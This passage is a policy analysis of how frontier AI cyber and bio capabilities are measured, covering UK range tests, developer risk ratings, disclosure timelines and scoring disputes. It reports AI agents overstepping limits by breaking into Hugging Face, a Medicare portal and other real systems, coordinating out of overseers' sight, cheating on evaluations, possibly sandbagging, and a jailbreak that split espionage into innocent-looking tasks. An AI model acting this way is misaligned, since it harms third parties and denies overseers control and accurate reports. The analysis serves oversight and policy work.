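AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is right in the sense that better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve the results. The models also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had tightened its controls after agents in an earlier test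 took action against real people.

But the range was also easier than AISI intended. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. AISI had to turn off one of Windows's security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. So the results are a lower bound on what the models can do with more effort on this network, but not on how often they would get into a real company with good security.

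AISI plans to correct the error and test starting positions both outside and inside the network. It also expects to test other companies' models, but the December results cover only OpenAI's. An official therefore can't use Zero Energy to compare Astra with Google's Gemini 4 Argon or with Anthropic's newest models.

### OpenAI's ratings, from High to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and the model's system card says it did so as a precaution. Later tests make that caution look reasonable, but they don't show that the model clearly deserved the rating. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3-Codex could do about half of the tasks that take a human expert around three hours. However, AISI never saw it finish The Last Ones, and it can't have averaged more than 16 of the 32 steps, because that was the average for the best model before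 Mythos Preview.

OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", so the label covered models of quite different ability. On Irregular's individual tasks, Sol succeeded 94% of the time at simulated network attacks and 85% at finding and exploiting flaws. An official who was told only the ratings in February and in the summer would have had little idea how much had changed.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical. According to OpenAI, this means that Astra, "with the right tools and access", can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

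OpenAI's published evidence for this was mixed. The perfect score on ExploitBench was weak support, since OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen the answers. The two unknown flaws were stronger support, because Astra can't have memorised them. Experts had also led tests against a hardened browser and operating system. But two new flaws in one browser component don't show that Astra can do the same to "many" systems.

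Irregular's outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, partly supports OpenAI's rating. It reports that Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets and could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but did not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. Whether this contradicts OpenAI's rating is unclear, because OpenAI's framework doesn't distinguish between well-protected and fully hardened systems.

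The Zero Energy results came three months later and concern the other part of the definition, the ability to devise new kinds of attack from only a general goal. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they developed new techniques to reach it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI said the results support the Critical rating for both models.

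OpenAI's decision in September therefore looks correct in hindsight, though it was partly a judgement at the time. That seems acceptable, because waiting until December for better evidence would have left a model that probably needed stronger protections without them for three months. An official who receives such a rating should still ask which part of the definition the company thinks the model meets, and which test result supports that.

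### Networks without defenders

Most ranges have nobody defending them. The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy had defensive software, but no people watching for intruders and no human or AI team to respond to them.

This could change the results a great deal. Suppose each of 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting a security team that then shuts the attacker out. The team would stop 81% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, or 28% if the chance were 1% per step. Nobody has published such a figure for a frontier model on an AISI range, so an official can't adjust the results for detection.

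In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but the two scored about the same on evasion (52% and 51%). If evasion in these tests resembles avoiding a real security team, this suggests that models have improved much more at breaking in than at staying hidden. A typical run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours, which would give an alert team time to react. A team that works only office hours might have much less time, since the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

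Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has the same reservation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and said it was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Real companies have old machines that nobody has updated for years. Many organisations also have no security team, so a simulated network without defenders may be fairly close to the conditions at a small hospital or town council.

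In its review of the evidence on Mythos Preview, the research organisation Epoch AI describes a simpler objection from sceptics, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This counts against the most dramatic predictions, but it is weaker evidence of what models can do, because the public version of a model has safeguards that testers switch off, and because attackers take time to learn new tools.

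### What the results say about non-experts

AISI used ranges to test what models do alone and did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. The EU's code of practice is concerned with lowering the barriers for people. How well a model performs alone is related to how much it helps people, but an official can't infer one directly from the other.

The argument for treating these results as evidence about novices is that a user needs no hacking skill if the model can work from a goal alone. If GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a network by itself for $168, a person who has never hacked anything could in principle use it to do the same by giving it the same goal.

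The counterargument is that AISI's experts prepared each run by switching off the safeguards, setting up the model with its tools and placing it next to the target. A beginner would have to do all of this, and also choose a victim, gain initial access and avoid detection. AISI itself lists gaining access and outpacing defenders among the remaining barriers, as quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

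A model that can't finish an attack on its own may still be a great help to an expert. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. An experienced hacker could often have taken over where it got stuck and finished the attack, but a novice probably couldn't have. A test of the model alone would record the same failure in both cases, so for models like this, the range results understate the help to experts and may overstate the help to beginners.

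This distinction should matter less as models improve. Once a model finishes every run, there are no failed runs for an expert to rescue, and the remaining barriers are getting access to the model and preparing the attack. Range results are therefore stronger evidence about what novices could do with Astra than they were for Mythos Preview.

The NCSC found that recent AI tools had made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper but had not given attackers any abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. If so, the tools' main effect so far has been to let people who could already hack do more of it.

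California's SB 53 fits these tests better than the EU's code does, because its cyber provision covers attacks that models carry out without meaningful human oversight. A company could hardly deny that a model that solves Zero Energy in every run has a capability relevant to that provision.

### The same skills in defence

Defenders also need to find flaws before they can fix them. OpenAI is reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra discovered to the software's maintainers, and AISI says that defenders have used recent models to make significant advances in finding flaws. An official therefore can't tell from a high score on a cyber test whether releasing the model would do more harm than good.

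Defenders can give a model their own source code and full access to their network, and they don't have to hide as attackers do. At $168 a run, even a fairly small company could have a model attack its systems every month, then repair the flaws it finds. But an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has missed, and repairs can be slow. A model can find a flaw in a few hours, while fixing it may require a hospital to take its machines offline or wait for a supplier. Haigh wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, but many are far from able to do so.

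The balance therefore depends largely on who gets the model first. A company can give defenders early access and keep the strongest cyber abilities from everyone else, but this works only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In July, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber ability by less than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra by the summer of 2027. Defenders would then have less than a year from Astra's release to find and fix the vulnerabilities it can exploit, including any time officials spend waiting for a capability report.

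## Evidence from real misuse and real incidents

Real incidents leave a less complete record than planned tests, in which testers choose the task and count the attempts. Spies and criminals don't publish their failures, and an AI agent can break into a real system before anyone knows to record it. Governments have often learned of such cases weeks or months late.

### People who used models to attack

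In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to target about 30 organisations. The attackers split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was helping with defensive security tests. They broke into a small number of the organisations.

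Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The remaining 10% to 20% may have mattered most. The attackers could argue that those few decisions amounted to "meaningful human oversight", which would put the campaign outside the cyber part of California's SB 53. People also had to check Claude's results because it made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Anthropic didn't publish the technical traces that other companies would need to look for the same attackers, so outsiders had to take much of its account on trust.

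The campaign provides little evidence about non-experts, because a state-sponsored group already has skilled hackers. A case in Anthropic's August 2025 threat report is more relevant. A criminal used Claude to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it to others for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that he couldn't have built the main parts without the model. This is plausible, but it's a judgement about one man, and there was no comparison group. He might have managed with another company's model or by paying a programmer.

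Threat reports of this kind mostly describe accounts that a developer has found and banned. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but that total included scams and propaganda as well as hacking. It also said that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up old methods, which matches the findings of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers cannot count the people they failed to notice, or those who downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on their own machines, where the developer has no logs.

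Governments sometimes find misuse themselves. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) describes an August advisory in which the NSA and other agencies reported that attackers had used AI-generated scripts, disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, to gather information about industrial controllers. This is evidence that attackers use AI against important machinery, but gathering information is an early stage of an attack. An official would also need to know whether the attackers could have written the scripts without AI.

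### Attempts to get help with weapons

There is much less public evidence about weapons, and the best-documented cases involve explosives. After a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025, police said he had used ChatGPT to research explosives. OpenAI said the model had given him publicly available information along with warnings. The public learned of his questions only after the explosion, and it is unclear whether an ordinary search engine would have served him just as well.

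A developer could report how many requests for weapons help its filters block, but the total would be hard to interpret. Suppose ten of every million people who ask a model about biology want to make a weapon. A filter that flags nine of those ten and only 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 1,009 of every million people, more than 99% of them harmless. The count would miss the tenth person, and it might also miss someone who asked many harmless-looking questions over several months.

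If officials knew that 100 people had seriously tried and all had failed, they could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 3%. But they don't know how many people have tried, so they can't infer such a limit from the absence of a known attack. They therefore have to rely on the trials and expert panels much more for weapons than for hacking.

### AI agents that broke into real systems

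Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. About half reached an outside party. He counts more than 80 himself, but doesn't explain how he separated one incident from another.

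The most serious incident was the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, a swarm of its agents probably carried it out between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their cyber abilities. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the attack.

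The Hugging Face incident was less surprising as evidence of hacking skill than the headlines suggested, because AISI had already reported in April that a model could take over a small simulated network. But this target was real, and the incident provided evidence that agents might attack one without being asked. It also showed that agents could coordinate, which a test of a single agent can't measure. Geoff Webb of Monash University told SBS News, in *'Literally terrifying'*, that he was frightened by what a malicious actor could do with the same systems. His fear is reasonable, although such a person would also have to obtain the models and pay to run hundreds of agents at once.

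Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it as a message board. OpenAI kept quiet about this for weeks. If it had noticed and reported the incident before July, officials would have known that its agents could find their own ways to communicate.

Anthropic's breaches were different because the models were doing roughly what the testers had asked, but to the wrong targets. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of the company's models got into real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Claude Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. TechRadar explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in an offline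 simulation, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet.

This makes the breaches weaker evidence that the models ignore instructions. They are still useful evidence of skill, because the victims were working organisations, whereas AISI's ranges have no human defenders. To judge how much skill the breaches show, an official would need to know how well defended each victim was and how many other organisations the models had tried to breach.

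Moving such tests from companies to a government body wouldn't remove the danger, since agents in one of AISI's own tests also took action against real people.

The table compares when people learned of some of these cases. A dash marks a date missing from the press and company accounts.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it | When an authority was told | When the public was told |
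|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign using Claude | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | During the ten-day investigation that followed | 13 November 2025 |
| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | — | — | 30 July 2026 |
| Breach of three companies by Google's Gemini | May 2026 | Confirmed about four months later | — | By October 2026 |
| Medicare portal, OpenAI | 18 June 2026 | 11 August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
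| Hugging Face, OpenAI | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | — | 16 July 2026, by Hugging Face |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, Anthropic | 18 July 2026 | About 28 September 2026 | — | October 2026 |

Anthropic took 72 days to notice a message its own model had sent to the police, much longer than it took to catch the human attackers in 2025. The company may have been watching its customers for misuse more closely than it was watching its internal tests. CNA reports that in some other incidents, developers disclosed breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them.

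### The Medicare breach, day by day

Australia's case is the best documented from the government's side. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. When the agent couldn't get some of the data, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files, but the government doesn't believe it reached any personal information. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) says researchers called the incident the first autonomous hack of a government website.

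The breach happened on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI found it 54 days later, on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI took another 30 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and the public found out 14 days after that. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

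OpenAI looked for such cases only because of the Hugging Face attack. It then reviewed what Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. Without the attack, the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden much longer.

The government then lost time of its own. Documents released to parliament on 23 November, which Information Age used to reconstruct the events, describe what happened to OpenAI's email:

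- At 2.42 am on 10 September, it arrived in an inbox meant for security tips from the public.
- On the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours later, staff found it in a daily check.
- On 15 September, after a weekend, they confirmed the flaw, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency) and took the portal offline.
- On 19 September, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it.

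The institute, which had the most reason to ask what the agent could do, was therefore among the last to know. That afternoon, an aide to the responsible minister asked whether anyone had told the institute. The agency's security chief replied that nobody had, because his team had treated the problem as a cyber incident and concentrated on checking and fixing it.

Services Australia rated the impact "low", and a briefing for the minister said the breach had no regulatory implications. The rating was a fair measure of the damage. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles also called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But an agent had found a way into a government server on its own after the system refused its requests, and a scale based on lost data does not capture that. Officials who rank incidents by damage will rank some of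 the most informative ones lowest.

It is less clear how much skill the agent needed. The portal was an old system that the minister wanted to retire, and many human hackers could probably have broken into it, so this breach doesn't show that the agent could break into a modern, well-defended network.

The government ordered a Rapid Review of its arrangements in September and accepted all 18 recommendations in November. It didn't publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The emails are therefore more useful than the review for learning what went wrong, but the recommendations do suggest what the reviewers thought was missing. One is that the government consider mandatory, time-limited reports that cover misaligned behaviour (actions an AI's developer didn't intend) as well as cyber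 incidents. Another, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), concerns legal protections for companies that report incidents and near misses.

OpenAI's later conduct suggests that faster notice is possible. Jason Kwon, its strategy chief, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet contact. He said this had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another case of improper access. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have told Australia a month earlier by writing as soon as it found the breach, but it would have needed the alarm to give notice in June.

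### Incidents without a count of attempts

Thirty disclosed incidents can't be turned into a useful rate without knowing how many times an agent both faced an obstacle and could access a real system, and no developer has published that figure. Dividing the incidents by billions of runs gives a tiny number, but in most of those runs the agent probably had no reason to attack anything or no internet connection.

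The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how well it monitors for them. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents a year. One detects 80% of them and reports 16, while the other detects 20% and reports four. The second company looks four times as safe because its monitoring is worse. Infobae reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had checked hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. His statement is more informative than silence because he described what the company checked, but it would be more informative with an estimate of how often the check misses cases.

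Evidence can also be lost when an intrusion is discovered late. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, according to TechRadar. If an agency with that policy had been breached on 18 June, it would have started deleting the relevant logs on 16 September, the day after the Australian Signals Directorate learned of the Medicare breach. Services Australia could still review logs and compare them with OpenAI's account, but a victim of an incident that took Google four months to confirm might have had no logs left to compare.

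### The October 2026 guidance

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices that deal with incidents during the training or testing of AI agents. The document uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", or SI.

It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. National Law Review explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The harm need not involve hacking, and the document's examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders.

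An "SI control near-miss" is an event that didn't become an incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might start looking for a way out of its test environment and set off an alarm. Reports of near misses would be particularly valuable because they can reach officials before anyone is hurt.

An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This definition excludes a lot of evidence about dangerous capabilities.

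| Case | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | Yes | The agents left the task their operator had set |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | Arguable | The testers asked for attacks, but not on real organisations |
| The 2025 espionage campaign | No | People directed the attacks |
| A novice gets a workable weapons plan from a model | No | The novice asked for it |
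| A criminal hides commands in a web page and takes control of an agent | No | An adversary instructed the agent |
| GPT-6 Astra solves the Zero Energy range | No | AISI asked it to |

The definition suits its purpose of helping developers keep control of their agents. But a government that received every report the document asks for would still not learn about a model that obediently helped anyone who wanted a weapon. NIST may fill part of this gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering separate guidance on harm from misuse and malfunction.

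The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, so it gives victims little help, but it tells developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised and to meet their existing legal duties to report cyber incidents. It then asks them to share details of control incidents and near misses with CAISSI, the federal AI testing centre, and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

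The agencies' advice on preserving evidence could be the most useful part for judging capabilities. They say developers should keep the model's weights, the test environment and time-stamped logs of the agent's actions, including those the system blocked. They suggest replaying an incident to check that new controls would have caught it. An investigator could also use this material to get the count of attempts that the original incident lacked, by putting the model back in the same position 100 times in a sealed copy of the environment and recording how often it tries to break out and how often it succeeds.

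## Why tests of the same model give different results

Two competent teams can test the same model and report very different scores. Chance explains some of the gap, but testers also choose which version of the model to test, how much help and computing power to give it, and which answers to count as correct. The model may have seen the questions before, or may behave differently because it recognises a test. An official who doesn't know these details can conclude that two models differ when only the tests do.

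### Safeguards and refusals

On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions. On the questions it did answer, SecureBio found that it scored higher than GPT-5.5, which got 64.7%. If refusals count as wrong, Opus 4's score falls below 10%. An accurate report could therefore rank the model among the best or present it as nearly useless to someone working with dangerous pathogens, depending on how it scores refusals.

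The higher figure may be too high, because a model presumably refuses the most dangerous-looking questions and the few it answers may be easier. Testing a version that rarely refuses avoids this problem. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biology filters off, and the model refused only 0.1% of the exam questions.

Switching off the filters also makes it harder to compare models' safeguards. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on a SecureBio test of whether models refuse harmful requests. But GPT-5.5 was tested with its filters off and GPT-5.4 with them on, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse in public use.

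Results also depend on what testers count as a refusal. On one protein-design task, GPT-5.5 said in every run that it couldn't help, then often researched an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. A tester who recorded only the refusals would report that the model gave no help.

Testing a model without its safeguards may still understate what it can do. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. They recommend testing both versions because the extra training that stops a model from refusing may damage some of its skills.

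### Prompts, tools and memory

A model needs software around it to pass it the task, carry out its actions and manage its memory. Testers call this software a harness, and changing it can affect a score more than switching to a new model does.

ARC-AGI-3 is a general test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. It doesn't measure skill with weapons or hacking. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses features OpenAI designed for its models. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring test also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra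 scored 96.7% in OpenAI's preferred set-up.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The standard harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time.

News outlets then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made this comparison. It makes Astra look about 13 times as good as Sol. With the standard harness for both, Astra's score is still eight times as high.

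ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, and a capability report should do the same. A standard harness is fairer for ranking models. But an attacker can use whatever set-up works best, so an official who sees only the standard result may badly underestimate the danger.

Extra training can also draw out abilities. According to AISI, research on elicitation has found improvements comparable to training with five to twenty times as much computation. If so, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of California's threshold, could perform like one trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26. Better prompts and tools wouldn't add to the training total, so the law still wouldn't cover the model.

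### The computing budget

Results on hacking tests depend heavily on how much computation a model may use on each attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon, at an 80% success rate, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

A fixed token limit affects the hardest tasks most. AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

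Newer models also make better use of a large budget. When AISI used the larger limit for models released over the past year, its trend line for progress was about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. Tests with a low fixed limit therefore understate the capabilities of the newest models most.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points, which in this example is about 5.4 points over about 4.6 doublings. If a company's threshold were 20%, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens. A company that stopped testing at 10 million could truthfully report that its model was below the threshold.

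A larger token budget doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which government testing institutes used Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles. Raising one model's token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, even though the model had reached the limit on about 81% of the puzzles it failed. This is weak evidence against AISI's finding, because a single doubling is a small step, but it shows that reaching the limit doesn't prove that more tokens would have helped.

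The gains from extra computation also vary sharply between benchmarks, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), higher spending improved results on Cybench but not reliably on a test of investigating attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the investigation test with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. AISI suspects that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. It may therefore help less with written questions about biology, where the model gets no feedback when its answer is wrong.

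An official can't correct for all this with a standard multiplier. AISI wants testers to publish a curve showing how the score changes with the budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the model can probably do more than the final score indicates.

The number of attempts also affects the score. *CT0* (2026), a paper about a cybersecurity model, argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". It also warns against comparing the best of several attempts with a single attempt. A model with a 30% chance of solving each puzzle will solve about 83% of them at least once in five independent tries, but a model that always solves the same 30% and never solves the others will still score 30%. An official needs the results for each task to tell these cases apart.

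### The scoring rule

Testers can also disagree about what to do when a model cheats. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on a general set of software tasks, this time at a 50% success rate. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

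| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester excludes those attempts. If the model's time horizon is set at a 50% success rate, these tasks are beyond it under the first rule but within it under the other two.

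The middle estimate in METR's table is so uncertain because Sol cheated on several of the most informative tasks, and excluding those attempts left METR with no data on those tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who saw only that number could conclude that Sol was no better than an older Anthropic model, while someone who saw only "more than 270 hours" might think it could do nearly seven weeks of work by itself. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

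METR's usual rule makes sense for measuring software skills, because a stolen answer doesn't show that the model can write the program. It is less suitable for hacking tests, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has failed the task but shown a skill the official wants to know about. A report should therefore give the number of honest successes, failures and attempts to cheat, so readers can apply their own rule.

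The answer format can change how two models compare. OpenAI's report on o3 used an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, suggesting no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, where a model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The question sets also differed slightly, but the easier format had probably reached its limit at 59%.

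The format also affects comparisons with humans. Reed and colleagues' chart for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the model's score in the easier format with experts' scores in the harder one. They disclose this in a note, but a reader who misses it will overestimate the model's advantage.

### Questions that are too easy or have leaked

A test stops being useful for comparing the best models once they all score near the top. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, lists scores for two models, Sol and Astra, on two tests of exploiting software flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from Sol's 78.5%, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from Sol's 30.3%. Even if the next model is better than Astra, it can't score higher on ExploitBench, though ExploitGym still leaves plenty of room for improvement.

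A test's practical maximum can also be below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong. McCaslin and colleagues cite work by Justen, who found that scores on several biology tests had levelled off well below 100%, probably for this reason. A score of 85% on such a test may be the practical maximum.

In May, AISI warned that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens on its narrow cyber tasks, success rates would be too high to calculate time horizons reliably, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Unless AISI has since added tasks longer than 12 hours, its later time horizon estimate of 14 hours is longer than any task it has tested, so the exact number deserves some caution.

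Leaked questions also raise scores, because a model can memorise the answers. A model that has memorised a fifth of the answers and can solve 40% of the other questions will score 52%. Testers could check how far leaks explain Astra's lower score on the newer ExploitBench flaws by testing an older model, one that hasn't seen the original flaws, on both sets. If the older model's score fell by about as much as Astra's, the newer flaws were probably just harder.

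### Models that recognise a test

METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, but didn't report in its summary how often this happened. AISI has measured a related behavior, how often models break the rules of its cyber tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, with 475 runs for each model.

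With 475 runs, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the differences among OpenAI's models could easily be due to chance. AISI warns that the monitor it used may miss some attempts, so the true rates are probably higher. If the monitor caught four out of five attempts, a detected rate of 12% would mean a true rate of 15%. Asking the models about the cheating is little help, since most of them didn't admit to it.

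In one case, AISI accidentally set up a test that was impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's testing systems by writing and running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The score alone would have shown only a failure.

A model that recognises a test could also fail on purpose. If it did this on a fifth of the tasks, a true success rate of 50% would appear as 40%. Failing on purpose can hide an ability but can't create one, so this possibility casts much more doubt on low scores than on high ones. METR says that if measured rates of bad behaviour fall sharply in future models, the models may have learned to avoid detection.

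### Attempts to make reports consistent

McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard deals with many of these problems for question sets on chemistry and biology. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, the test and its scoring, elicitation, results, comparisons with people, and interpretation.

The STREAM standard still has gaps. A report can get partial credit for elicitation by listing the methods, and full credit only if it also states the token or time limit. The standard doesn't cover hacking, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming or trials with people. Because STREAM assesses only the reporting, a developer can score well by clearly describing a poor test.

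Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against the standard. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. None of the reports met the remaining seven. In particular, none gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

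The three reports also left out different information. All of them used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google's was the only one that gave labelled confidence intervals and the only one that left out the human scores. Each developer could improve its report considerably just by adding the details that the others included.

All three reports came out before STREAM did, so this check doesn't show whether developers follow it now. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that already published more than most. Some later reports are better in places. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, gives numerical warning levels and shows how refusals affect the scores.

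#### Government guidance and joint tests

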